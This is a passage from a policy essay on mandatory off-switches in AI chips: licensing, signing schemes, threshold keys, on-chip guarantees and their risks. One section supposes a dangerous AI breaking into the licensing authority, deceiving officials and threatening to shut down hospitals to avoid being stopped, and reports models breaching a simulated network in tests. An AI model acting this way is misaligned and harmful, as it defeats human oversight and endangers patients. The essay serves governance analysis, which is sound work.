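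In other ways the comparison is weak. Clipper exposed what people said, whereas an off-switch need not reveal what a chip is computing. Blaze's method let owners shut the government out but didn't help anyone listen to other people's calls, so it is a poor example of a backdoor helping hackers. People could also refuse to buy Clipper phones. If off-switches were mandatory, buyers couldn't avoid them, so public distrust alone might not be enough to end one with serious flaws.

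### A manufacturer and its customers

The nearest case of a manufacturer disabling its customers' machines involves solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the kind that homes and power grids use. The blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working on November 15, 2024. Their screens displayed a message that owners were not allowed to use the inverters in the United States, the United Kingdom or Pakistan. The post also mentions reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. A reader in Costa Rica commented that Deye took 16 days to send a code that restored his power, but nobody has publicly confirmed his account.

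The motive may have been commercial, because Sol-Ark had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States and other firms were selling Deye-branded ones there. Deye, however, says in heise online's *Photovoltaics* that the inverters lacked American safety certification, and that each one regularly checks whether it is authorised and displays a warning if the check fails. It says that only "a few inverters" displayed the message and that it did not control them remotely. But in a Reuters report that appears in thinc.blog's *Did China Build “Kill Switches” into Solar Devices?* (2025), three people familiar with the matter said that someone in China had disabled the inverters. Reuters could not determine how many had stopped.

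If Deye's account is right, the inverters stopped without a command from abroad, much as a chip would when its licence expired, but the effect on a household that loses power is much the same. A chip maker that issued licences could refuse to renew them for cards imported from a country where they were cheaper, bought second-hand or repaired without permission, and call each refusal a safety measure.

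A mandate could prevent this by giving a public body control of the licences, but the CNAS design would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew them. The inverter case is also limited evidence of how much harm a manufacturer would do, because nobody outside the companies seems to know whether it involved dozens of homes or thousands.

### A thief or an enemy state with the key

The damage a thief could do with the authority's secret key depends on the design. If chips obey a signed stop command, anyone with the key can stop all the chips they can reach. If chips need an expiring licence, the thief can't cancel existing licences but can issue new ones, which could let smugglers keep their chips running indefinitely. In Petrie's design, the authority might be unable to repair the damage because the matching public key is a permanent part of each chip.

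An enemy that wanted to stop chips with expiring licences would attack the authority's licence servers. Suppose each chip asks for a new licence when half of the old one remains. If licences last 12 hours, the first chips would stop six hours after the servers failed, and all of them would stop within 12. If licences last 30 days, the authority would have at least 15 days to restore the servers before any chip stopped. Shorter licences would therefore stop a dangerous system sooner, but they would also leave the authority less time for repairs.

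Intruders have taken over a government's secret access before. The NSA promoted Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. Anyone who had secretly chosen one of its constants could predict the numbers. Juniper Networks used Dual EC in some of its firewalls. In 2015 the company found unauthorised code in them, and researchers worked out that someone had replaced Juniper's constant, which could have let the intruder decrypt private traffic. CPO Magazine, which wrongly attributes the firewalls to the security company RSA, reports suspicions that the Chinese government backed the hackers. The case shows that one government may exploit a weakness that another built for its own use. However, it involved spying rather than shutdown, and an intruder would find it much harder to replace a key built into a circuit than a number in software.

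Solar inverters also suggest that an enemy might need to control only a small share of the machines. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could widely disrupt Europe's electricity supply. Chinese inverters connect more than 200 gigawatts, so that is 2 per cent of the total or less. In DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026), Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council puts the threshold at about 10 gigawatts. His organisation represents European manufacturers, who would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors.

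DW reports that in May 2026 the European Commission stopped the EU funds it manages from paying for Chinese inverters, but that there is no known case of anyone using them to shut down part of a European grid. Reuters had reported that American experts found undocumented communication devices in some inverters, but its two sources were anonymous. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, found the Reuters article short on facts and wanted more details and credible named sources.

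### An AI system that gains control of the switch

A dangerous AI system would have a strong reason to attack an off-switch meant to stop it. It might break into the licensing authority and approve licences for the chips it was running on. It might also block licence renewals for the computers people were using to find it, or deceive an official into blocking them. If it gained control of a stop command, it could threaten to shut down every hospital on the network unless its operators left it alone.

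No AI system is known to have done any of this, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had not planted a route for them to find. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

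The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warns that the tests do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

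A licensing authority would presumably keep its secret key in special hardware, away from its office network. But an intruder might not need to steal the key if it controlled the computers that approve requests, because the hardware would sign whatever those computers sent. The speed of progress is also a problem for designers. Ansari's estimate implies that an off-switch could take at least five and a half years to develop and become widespread, whereas the models' results in this test went from complete failure to complete success in months.

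### An official or engineer who makes a mistake

An official could enter the wrong range of serial numbers, or an engineer could release faulty firmware. CrowdStrike, an American company whose security software runs on many business computers, made a well-known error of this kind on July 19, 2024. It sent out an update to help its software recognise new attacks, but the update made the software look for 21 values when it had only 20, so it tried to read memory it shouldn't have and Windows crashed.

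CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Although these were fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and a later study of 2,232 American hospitals found signs of disrupted computer services at 759.

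CrowdStrike stopped computers by accident, without an off-switch. Any software that has deep access to a computer and updates automatically can cause this kind of failure, and an off-switch would add another way for it to happen. Recovery might be easier than it was for CrowdStrike's customers, because the authority could send out new licences. But if an error made chips reject valid licences, owners might have to replace the firmware on each machine, and if the error was in the circuits, they would have to replace the chips.

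A licensing system can also fail through neglect. In December 2018 a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to mobile phone networks, and about 32 million people in the United Kingdom lost mobile data for much of a day. If chips needed licences that expire, similar neglect by the licensing authority could stop every chip that depended on it.

Chips that shut down automatically could also do so by mistake. Kellerman quotes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for chips that could deactivate or limit themselves after moving to an unauthorised area. The three expect location checks to be accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. A slow network could therefore make a chip near a border appear to be on the wrong side, causing it to shut down.

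### Hospitals, power grids and defence

An off-switch meant to prevent a catastrophe could cause one, because a single fault could disable a service and its backup together. Critics call this a single point of failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital's AI system for reading emergency scans can run in either of two data centres, each out of service one day in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both are out on the same day only once in 1,000,000 days. Now suppose that the chips in both need licences from one authority, whose system fails one day in 10,000. The authority's system is ten times as reliable as either data centre, but the hospital now loses both centres about 100 times as often as before.

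Reber notes that Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic management systems. A narrow mandate would exclude most of these, since their chips aren't in AI data centres. But it would affect hospitals that send their scans to a cloud service.

A sudden shutdown could also endanger the power grid, because supply has to match demand at every moment. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so instantly stopping a million of them could remove up to 700 megawatts of demand, not counting cooling. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which removed around 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Operators avoided a blackout, but they had to reduce generation quickly. Stopping several million chips at once in one region could be much harder to manage, although an authority could reduce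 the danger by stopping them gradually.

Armed forces would be reluctant to depend on chips that an enemy might be able to shut down in the first hour of a war. A government could exempt its own forces' chips, but smugglers would then have a reason to steal or divert them. Allied armies that bought the same chips would need an exemption too, but the exporting state might prefer to keep the power to shut those chips down.

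### Supporters' replies

Supporters can reply that governments without an off-switch use less targeted measures. An export ban meant to keep chips from a country's army also denies them to its hospitals and universities. With licences, a government could allow the sales and later shut down only the chips that reached the army, if it could identify them. The order against Anthropic was also poorly targeted, since it named only foreign nationals but cut off every customer. An off-switch wouldn't have prevented this, because a chip can't detect a user's nationality.

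This is a good answer for foreign buyers who would otherwise get no chips, but a poor one for those who can already buy chips without a switch. A switch could stop chips they have already paid for and depend on, whereas a ban only prevents future purchases. The answer also doesn't address theft or mistakes.

Supporters can also argue that having no switch could be costly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrongful shutdown would cost $50 billion and has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year, for an expected cost of $1 billion a year. If the switch reduced the yearly chance of a $20 trillion AI disaster by 1 in 10,000, its expected benefit would be $2 billion a year, and it would be worth having. If it reduced that chance by only 1 in 100,000, it would not be worth having, because its expected benefit would be $200 million a year.

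Nobody knows the real figures, so people who agree about how the technology works may still reach opposite conclusions. The reply is most persuasive for large groups of data-centre chips, which might run a dangerous model, and least persuasive for home graphics cards. It applies mainly to accidents and attacks, and is weaker for political abuse, because a government that silences its critics doesn't suffer the harm itself.

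Slowing chips instead of stopping them would help most when the power is used by mistake. A hospital could usually cope if the software that reads its scans ran slowly, and the selective method that Ma and Forzani simulated might slow that software less than it slows a language model. But air-traffic radar can't safely fall behind, and slowing newspapers' chips during an election would still punish them. Slowing chips would also do little to protect against a thief who can repeat the order.

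Limiting the switch to large data centres would protect the satirist and other home users from most of these dangers, but it would give much less protection to people who depend on those data centres. The same chip may analyse a hospital's scans and later run a dangerous model, so an authority that shut down the chip would stop both.

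## Conditions a mandate should meet before it is accepted

Before a legislature makes anyone install chips with an off-switch, it can demand proof that certain protections work. Once the chips are running hospitals and newsrooms, it will find it hard to take back the power to shut them down. Each of the ten conditions below addresses a danger of signing, registration or shutdown, though nobody has proposed all ten together.

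| Condition | Danger it addresses | Test before the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A hardware threshold that excludes personal devices | Government files on ordinary computer owners | No product sold to households meets the definition, or will within ten years on current trends |
| No user identity in signatures | Officials tracing critics through their pictures | Researchers who have the issuer's records still can't tell which files share a maker |
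| No central log of outputs | Leaks and searches of what everyone has made | No output, or hash of one, leaves the owner's machine automatically |
| A court order for any tracing | Tracing for political reasons | The register's software won't run a search without a judge's digital signature |
| Separate bodies for signing, registration and shutdown | One office that can both identify and punish people | Staff of one body can't log in to another's systems |
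| Notice, appeal and compensation | Shutdown before the owner can object | A judge can rule before the owner's current licence runs out |
| Exemptions for critical services | Harm to patients and power grids | Hospitals keep working through a rehearsed shutdown |
| Public audit of designs | Hidden back doors | Outsiders can rebuild the firmware from published code and compare sample chips with the design |
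| Published records of every use | Secret shutdowns and secret favours | Chips reject any approval or order that is missing from a public log |
| An expiry date | Powers that outlive their purpose | Chips go on working after the law ends |

### Keeping ordinary users out of reach

Supporters of on-chip controls mostly accept a hardware threshold. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect that governments could exempt gaming cards. Nobody could recall the cards already sold, so controls on new ones would barely hinder criminals. Aarne and Petrie also think the US export rules of October 2023 show that a workable definition of an AI chip is possible, although those rules covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

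A threshold for groups of connected chips would protect households for longer than one for single chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, applies to clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Going by the export-rule scores of the H100 (15,800) and the fastest gaming card of early 2025 (6,700), a private buyer could connect

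16 × 15,800 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 38

of those cards before the treaty applied. If gaming cards kept improving at their recent rate, a single one would not reach the limit until the late 2050s. But 16 H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers, so the treaty would cover many university departments and small firms. And because a chip can't easily tell how many others its owner has connected, somebody would have to inspect buildings.

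If the threshold were lowered, people's main protection would be signatures that didn't identify them. The European Commission and WITNESS want markings that don't identify creators. Google's Pixel 10 already stops the public from linking photographs, but schemes that also stop the issuer from linking media files are still prototypes. A legislature should wait for a scheme that passes the test, because nobody can repair a failure once strangers have saved the signed pictures.

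In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) set a rule that their own chips send nothing to anyone unless the owner has reviewed and allowed it. This rule would also prevent a central log. That could make investigations harder, because a log may be the only way to trace AI text once someone has copied it without its signature. If a government or company kept a log anyway, the damage would depend on whether its entries included names.

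### Limits on officials

Engineers who design off-switches have mostly left the role of courts for others to work out. Petrie treats how an authority decides whom to license as outside the scope of the off-switch paper. Court orders have long been used in other fields. American police, for example, generally need one to tap a phone, but judges rarely refuse. In 2015 they authorised 4,148 wiretaps and denied none, according to the federal courts' annual report. Perhaps police apply only when they have a strong case. Even so, a court order does more to create a record of each search than to prevent bad ones. If judges approved every request to search the chip register, the satirist's main protection would again be a signature that led to no entry in the register.

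Separate bodies for signing, registration and shutdown would help only if they answered to different people. The Clinton administration split each Clipper key between two agencies, but the same president oversaw both. A better division might put registration under a trade regulator, the signing certificates under a standards body and the shutdown power under an international group. No country has tried this for AI chips. If a government took control of all three, only technical limits, such as signatures that do not identify the signer, would still restrain it.

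Notice and appeal protect an owner more if they come before a shutdown takes effect. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to obey an order while it appealed. If chips run on expiring licences, a legislature could protect owners better by requiring the authority to keep renewing a licence until a judge has ruled. A refusal to renew would then take effect more slowly than most supporters of an off-switch want.

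Compensation would protect companies better than critics. Suppose an authority wrongly stops 1,000 chips that a company rents out at $2 an hour each. A week's lost rent is

1,000 × $2 × 24 × 7 = $336,000

At the same rate, compensation for a week without her graphics card would be $336, which would not deter a government that wanted to silence the satirist before an election. The law would need to set a much larger fixed payment for shutdowns that interfere with speech.

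Exempting hospitals from a shutdown is difficult because a chip can't detect whether it is in a hospital. The authority could keep renewing licences for a list of exempt chips, but this requires a register, and officials might be tempted to add their friends' chips to it. Or hospitals could buy chips without a shutdown switch, but smugglers would then want those chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating chips for AI research from chips that only run finished models, so that services would keep running during a pause in research. Neither that idea nor the selective slowdown that Ma and Forzani simulated has been tested on real chips. If the exemptions failed, a hospital would need a way to work without AI, which it should rehearse anyway.

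### Audits, public records and an end date

People who distrust a chip can trust it more if they can study its design. Open projects such as OpenTitan already publish designs for a hardware root of trust. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory built it. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that inspectors test about one finished device in 1,000 and take detailed images of its circuits. If an attacker has slipped in *n* altered chips and inspectors examine a fraction *p* of all chips, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is

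1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 1,000 altered chips the chance is 63 per cent, but for 100 it is under 10 per cent. Inspectors might also examine an altered chip and miss the alteration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Petrie proposes building several kinds of security block into each chip, so that one hidden flaw doesn't defeat them all.

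Public records of every use have a working precedent on the web. Since 2018 the Chrome browser has rejected new website certificates that don't appear in public logs. In 2015 such logs helped Google discover that a well-known issuer had created certificates for Google's address without permission. A chip could similarly reject any licence that doesn't appear in a public log. A public log of refusals would be more sensitive, because it could reveal that a newspaper was under suspicion. If the authority withheld a licence without publishing anything, the owner would at least notice that it hadn't been renewed.

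Legislatures often renew powers that were meant to expire. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an end date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date for chip licensing is also a problem because every chip that needed a licence would stop working if the law ended and the licensing authority closed. For the same reason, Petrie warns that destroying all copies of the authority's key would permanently disable the chips.

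The authority could avoid this by publishing its secret key on the day the law expired. Every owner could then sign their own licences, and no later government could use the switch in those chips. If each batch of chips had its own key, which Petrie recommends for limiting theft, the authority could release one batch at a time. Nobody seems to have proposed ending a licensing scheme this way. It would work only if the people who held the key obeyed the law.

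### One approval for every chip

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed an off-switch that nobody could use to single out a particular owner. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it run only if it received signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

Petrie's licences each fit a single security block, so an authority that knew which chip was asking could refuse it. Buterin's signatures would not depend on the device. Each body might sign only the number of the week, *w*:

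*L* = Sign(*s*₁, *w*), Sign(*s*₂, *w*), Sign(*s*₃, *w*)

The same three signatures would work for every chip in the world, and anyone could pass them on. A government that wanted to stop two newspapers' computers before an election would have to persuade one of the bodies to stop everybody's, including the government's own. The chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly, so that the bodies couldn't secretly sign for an army during a pause. This version needs a reliable clock or counter inside the chip. Otherwise, an owner could block the next week's number and keep using the last one.

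Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI starts to become catastrophically dangerous. The remaining 1 to 10 per cent leaves some room for exempt hospitals and older chips that lack a shutdown switch. At the growth rate Petrie cites, chips without the switch would fall to a tenth of the total about 33 months after every new chip had one.

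Buterin also argues that having to go online every week for a signature would be annoying enough to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. This argument seems weak, since most phones and laptops are online every day. A better protection for home users is that the scheme couldn't punish them individually. It would need no register of owners, so an official would gain little by including the satirist's card in it.

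The same feature makes the scheme useless for several things supporters of an off-switch want. It can't disable smuggled chips while leaving others running, and it can't stop a stolen model running on 5,000 chips without stopping the rest of the world's industrial AI. It is suited only to a general emergency, and using it would be very expensive.

### How many signatures should be enough

Requiring all three bodies to sign gives each of them a veto over the world's AI. It also makes accidents more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that each body independently fails or refuses to sign in 0.1 per cent of weeks. All three sign in a given week with probability 0.999³, so the chance of at least one unwanted halt in a year of 52 weeks is

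1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14.5 per cent

If any two signatures are enough, the chips stop only when at least two bodies fail in the same week. The weekly chance is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 0.016 per cent over a year. Unwanted halts would come about once in six years under the first rule and once in 6,400 years under the second.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips | Chance of an unwanted halt in a year |
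|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one body | 14.5 per cent |
| Any two | Any two bodies together | 0.016 per cent |
| Any one | Only all three together | About 1 in 19 million |

These figures depend heavily on the three bodies being independent. If all three used the same software and it failed in one week out of 10,000, that fault alone would add about 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk, some 33 times the whole risk under the two-signature rule. Similarly, if two governments were allied, their two votes could amount to one.

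A longer licence would prevent many accidental shutdowns without removing anyone's veto. If each set of signatures lasted two weeks and the bodies still signed weekly, the chips would shut down by accident only if signing failed two weeks in a row. With all three signatures required, the yearly chance of this would fall from 14.5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, as long as one week's failure didn't make the next more likely. But a deliberate refusal could then take up to two weeks to stop the chips.

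Aarne and Petrie worry more about blackmail than about accidents. Suppose three blocs must all approve updates to the chips, and one secretly learns to defeat the controls on its own chips. It could then disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign, and keep using its own. Letting a majority extend the existing approval would prevent this, but any two blocs could still combine against the third. Under another of their options, which corresponds to the table's last row, a licence from any one of several major states keeps a chip running. A small country that feared a US shutdown might accept that arrangement, since China or the EU could still license its chips. It might not satisfy anyone who wanted to stop a dangerous project that one of those states supported.

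Under the draft treaty's simpler approach, the Executive Council could disable chips remotely if inspectors couldn't verify that their owners were complying.

### Splitting a key

A chip can check three separate signatures, as in Buterin's scheme. Alternatively, the bodies can produce one threshold signature, an approval that is valid only if a set number of independent parties sign. For a rule of any two out of three, a trusted set-up procedure hides the secret key *s* in a straight line:

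*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*

Here *a* is a random number, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number. The three bodies receive the points *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). Any two of them can combine their points to find the line and recover *s*. For example, the first two can calculate *s* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2). A body with only one point learns nothing about *s*, because every possible value of *s* gives a line through that point.

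The bodies can sign without reassembling the key, a step that would expose it to theft. In one common kind of signature, each body signs with its own share, and anyone can combine the partial signatures σ₁ and σ₂ the same way the shares would combine into the key, as σ = 2σ₁ − σ₂. The chip then checks σ with one public key, as if a single authority had signed.

Some systems only appear to share control. They keep the complete key in one secure module, which signs after checking that enough parties have approved. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) points out that such a module is still a single point of compromise. An intruder who can make it use the key bypasses every approver. A legislature that wants real shared control would have to ask whether the complete key exists anywhere.

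Requiring several countries to agree before anyone disables chips is still a concept, without a detailed design. Companies already use threshold signatures to guard cryptocurrency, but Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of AI training as speculative, with no prototype. Unsolved problems include how to choose the signatories and what the chips should do if a signatory doesn't answer.

### Rules that the chip checks for itself

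Shared keys limit who can give an order. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would reduce the need for orders by having the hardware check agreed rules locally. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could block or encrypt it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and blow microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip.

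Suppose countries agree to limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations. As chips work together on a model, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt recording how much computing went into its results. The next processor adds its work to the total. If the next step would take the total past 10²⁶, the processor blocks it. No official sees the model, and the owner doesn't have to report anything.

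Countries could change the rules through software updates, but the processor would accept an update only if a set number of the agreed parties had signed it. The designers would publish all the hardware designs and code, and owners could compile each update themselves to confirm that it matched the published version. A chip might have to install an update every three months or so to keep working. The chip could always go back to a permanent basic set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size, to stop governments from using updates to impose ever harsher ones. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights.

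The most important rule for the satirist would be the one that kept these processors out of her computer, and the designers agree that they belong only in specialised AI chips. A newspaper that rented time in a data centre would be much safer under a fixed rule about training runs than under an official who decides which chips may run. But the hardware that enforces such a rule could also enforce licences for particular devices, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a government could abuse.

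In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the technology was feasible, but not that it could be secure enough without making AI chips much worse value. They planned a demonstration device for under $5,000, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, after which industry would take over. Ansari notes that the guarantee processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip if it handled all the chip's traffic.

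Some rules would be hard for a chip to enforce. A chip can count operations, but it can't tell whether a user searching a program for security flaws wants to fix them or exploit them. Developers might also evade a size limit by splitting a model into parts that barely communicate. According to Aarne and Petrie, the permanent basic rules would be very hard to build into early versions. A rule forbidding unfair rules in future would also be very hard to build in, because nobody knows how to define unfairness precisely enough for a processor to check.

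Rival states would also have to trust the same device. China would have good reason to suspect a guarantee processor designed in California, even if the plans were published, and the United States would have the same reason to suspect one from Shenzhen. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each chip with two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their results differ. That would cost more and would let either bloc lock the other's chips.

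### Less intrusive means to the same ends

Inspectors can already enter data centres without new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international control of AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include kill switches. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten would cut the power to a whole building from one point. Someone would have to go to the site to do this, and everyone there would notice, so a government would find it harder to use secretly against one tenant. Cutting the power could still stop a hospital's cloud service.

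Inspectors can only visit places they know about. Satellite images reliably reveal sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the remaining 4.5 million belong to smaller known firms, but hundreds of thousands or millions have no known owner. Expiring licences would also stop hidden chips, but only those built with the switch, which today's chips lack.

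Another approach is to monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues describe a device for this that needs no processor that both sides trust. It would work as follows:

1. The data centre's traffic passes through the device, which computes hashes of it and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side.
2. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The owner can confirm that they get hashes and nothing else.
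3. The device overwrites parts of each message that could hide a secret signal. It uses random numbers that both sides choose together, with each committing to a number before seeing the other's, so that neither can control the result.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes and demand the matching data. The owner sends it to a secure facility, which checks it against the agreed rules without showing it to the inspectors.

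With the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, inspectors wouldn't have to trust the AI chips, and nobody would gain a way to stop the chips remotely. The device is still a design, though they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It wouldn't detect a forbidden computation whose results never left the building, and it depends on guards or cameras to make sure that no hidden cable bypasses it. Hidden data centres are outside its scope.

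It also reduces privacy, because the owner must keep the traffic for as long as the agreement requires in order to answer later challenges. If the satirist used a cloud service under this system, her request for a sulking minister would be stored, perhaps for years. A treaty would need to limit how long companies kept such data and forbid police from searching it. Otherwise, the monitoring would create the kind of log that a mandate should avoid.

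In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that countries can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing. They think this would become possible after about five years of serious effort, using narrow-purpose monitoring hardware and a shared data centre that both sides have verified. Ansari's shortest estimate for developing and spreading off-switches is roughly as long, so boundary monitoring isn't necessarily quicker. Its main advantages are that it can work with chips already in use and that an attacker who took over the monitoring equipment couldn't use it to stop every chip.

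None of these methods addresses fake voices made at home. Kherraz suggests signing authentic recordings, which would let news organisations prove what is real without marking what everyone else makes. This wouldn't help the grandmother on the telephone, because a real call from her grandson might not be signed either.

The law can also make people liable for harm they do with AI. Buterin would turn to a hardware pause only if liability proved too weak. Making users liable targets only the people who decide what the AI does. Since many users couldn't pay for serious harm, Buterin would also consider making AI developers and the companies that offer their models liable. Another suggestion is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, so that they have a reason to secure it.

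Liability needs no register of chips, but it works only if someone can find the defendant and the defendant can pay. The man with the cloned voice is already breaking the law, but the police may never catch him. Nobody could collect damages after a disaster that killed millions, and courts rarely make armies pay for their mistakes. Buterin considers both liability and the pause temporary, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what now takes a supercomputer.

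### If a later government repeals the safeguards

Opponents of a mandate can accept that all ten conditions are good and still reject it. A parliament that requires a court order for every search this year can quickly repeal that requirement five years from now, and the register and the switches will still be there. A future government with worse intentions would also have the flexibility that CNAS saw in installing the features early.

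If the safeguards were repealed, officials could immediately ignore the rules on court orders, notice and compensation, which exist only in law. Safeguards built into the chips would last longer. If existing chips accept only orders signed for every owner, a government would have to replace them before it could target one owner. Data centres replace their chips every few years, so even a hardware safeguard mainly delays the effect of a repeal, though courts and voters may be able to act in the meantime.

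Safeguards in updatable software fall in between, because they last as long as enough signatories refuse to change them. This is a reason to put some signatories outside any one parliament's control. Petrie and colleagues also suggest constitutional limits on what rules the chips may enforce. Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet, under which owners may refuse any update that gives them less freedom, so the rules can only loosen. That would largely address the fear of repeal, but the countries involved could not tighten the rules if AI turned out to be more dangerous than they thought.

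The designers reply that a government determined to control AI doesn't need special chips, because it could let only licensed cloud companies buy powerful processors and order those companies to watch their customers. This is a fair point about data centres, as the order to Anthropic showed, but a poor argument for putting switches in home computers, over which governments have no such power now.

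### If the safeguards make the switch too slow

People who fear an AI catastrophe have the opposite concern, that a switch that needs a court hearing, several foreign signatures and two weeks' notice may be useless against a system that copies itself to thousands of machines overnight. Adding signatories can also make a halt less likely. Suppose three bodies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to stop the chips in a real emergency. If all three must sign to keep the chips running, one refusal stops them, and the chance of a halt is 99.9 per cent. If any two signatures keep them running, the chance falls to 97.2 per cent. If one signature is enough, which is the rule that best prevents unwanted halts, it falls to 72.9 per cent.

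Even a quick refusal to renew approval takes effect only when the current approval expires, which could take almost a week in Buterin's scheme. Shorter approvals would reduce that delay but leave less time for repairs. Letting officials skip the safeguards in an emergency doesn't solve the problem either, because a government facing protests will call the protests an emergency.

A legislature could let the signatories halt every industrial chip immediately and explain themselves afterwards, because a halt that includes the government's own chips is hard to use against a political opponent. Refusing a licence to one owner is easy to abuse, so that owner's licence would stay valid until a judge had ruled. Under these rules, an authority couldn't quickly stop 5,000 chips running a stolen model without stopping everyone else's too. A general halt would also stop hospitals' chips, unless the law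 had excluded them from the scheme from the start.
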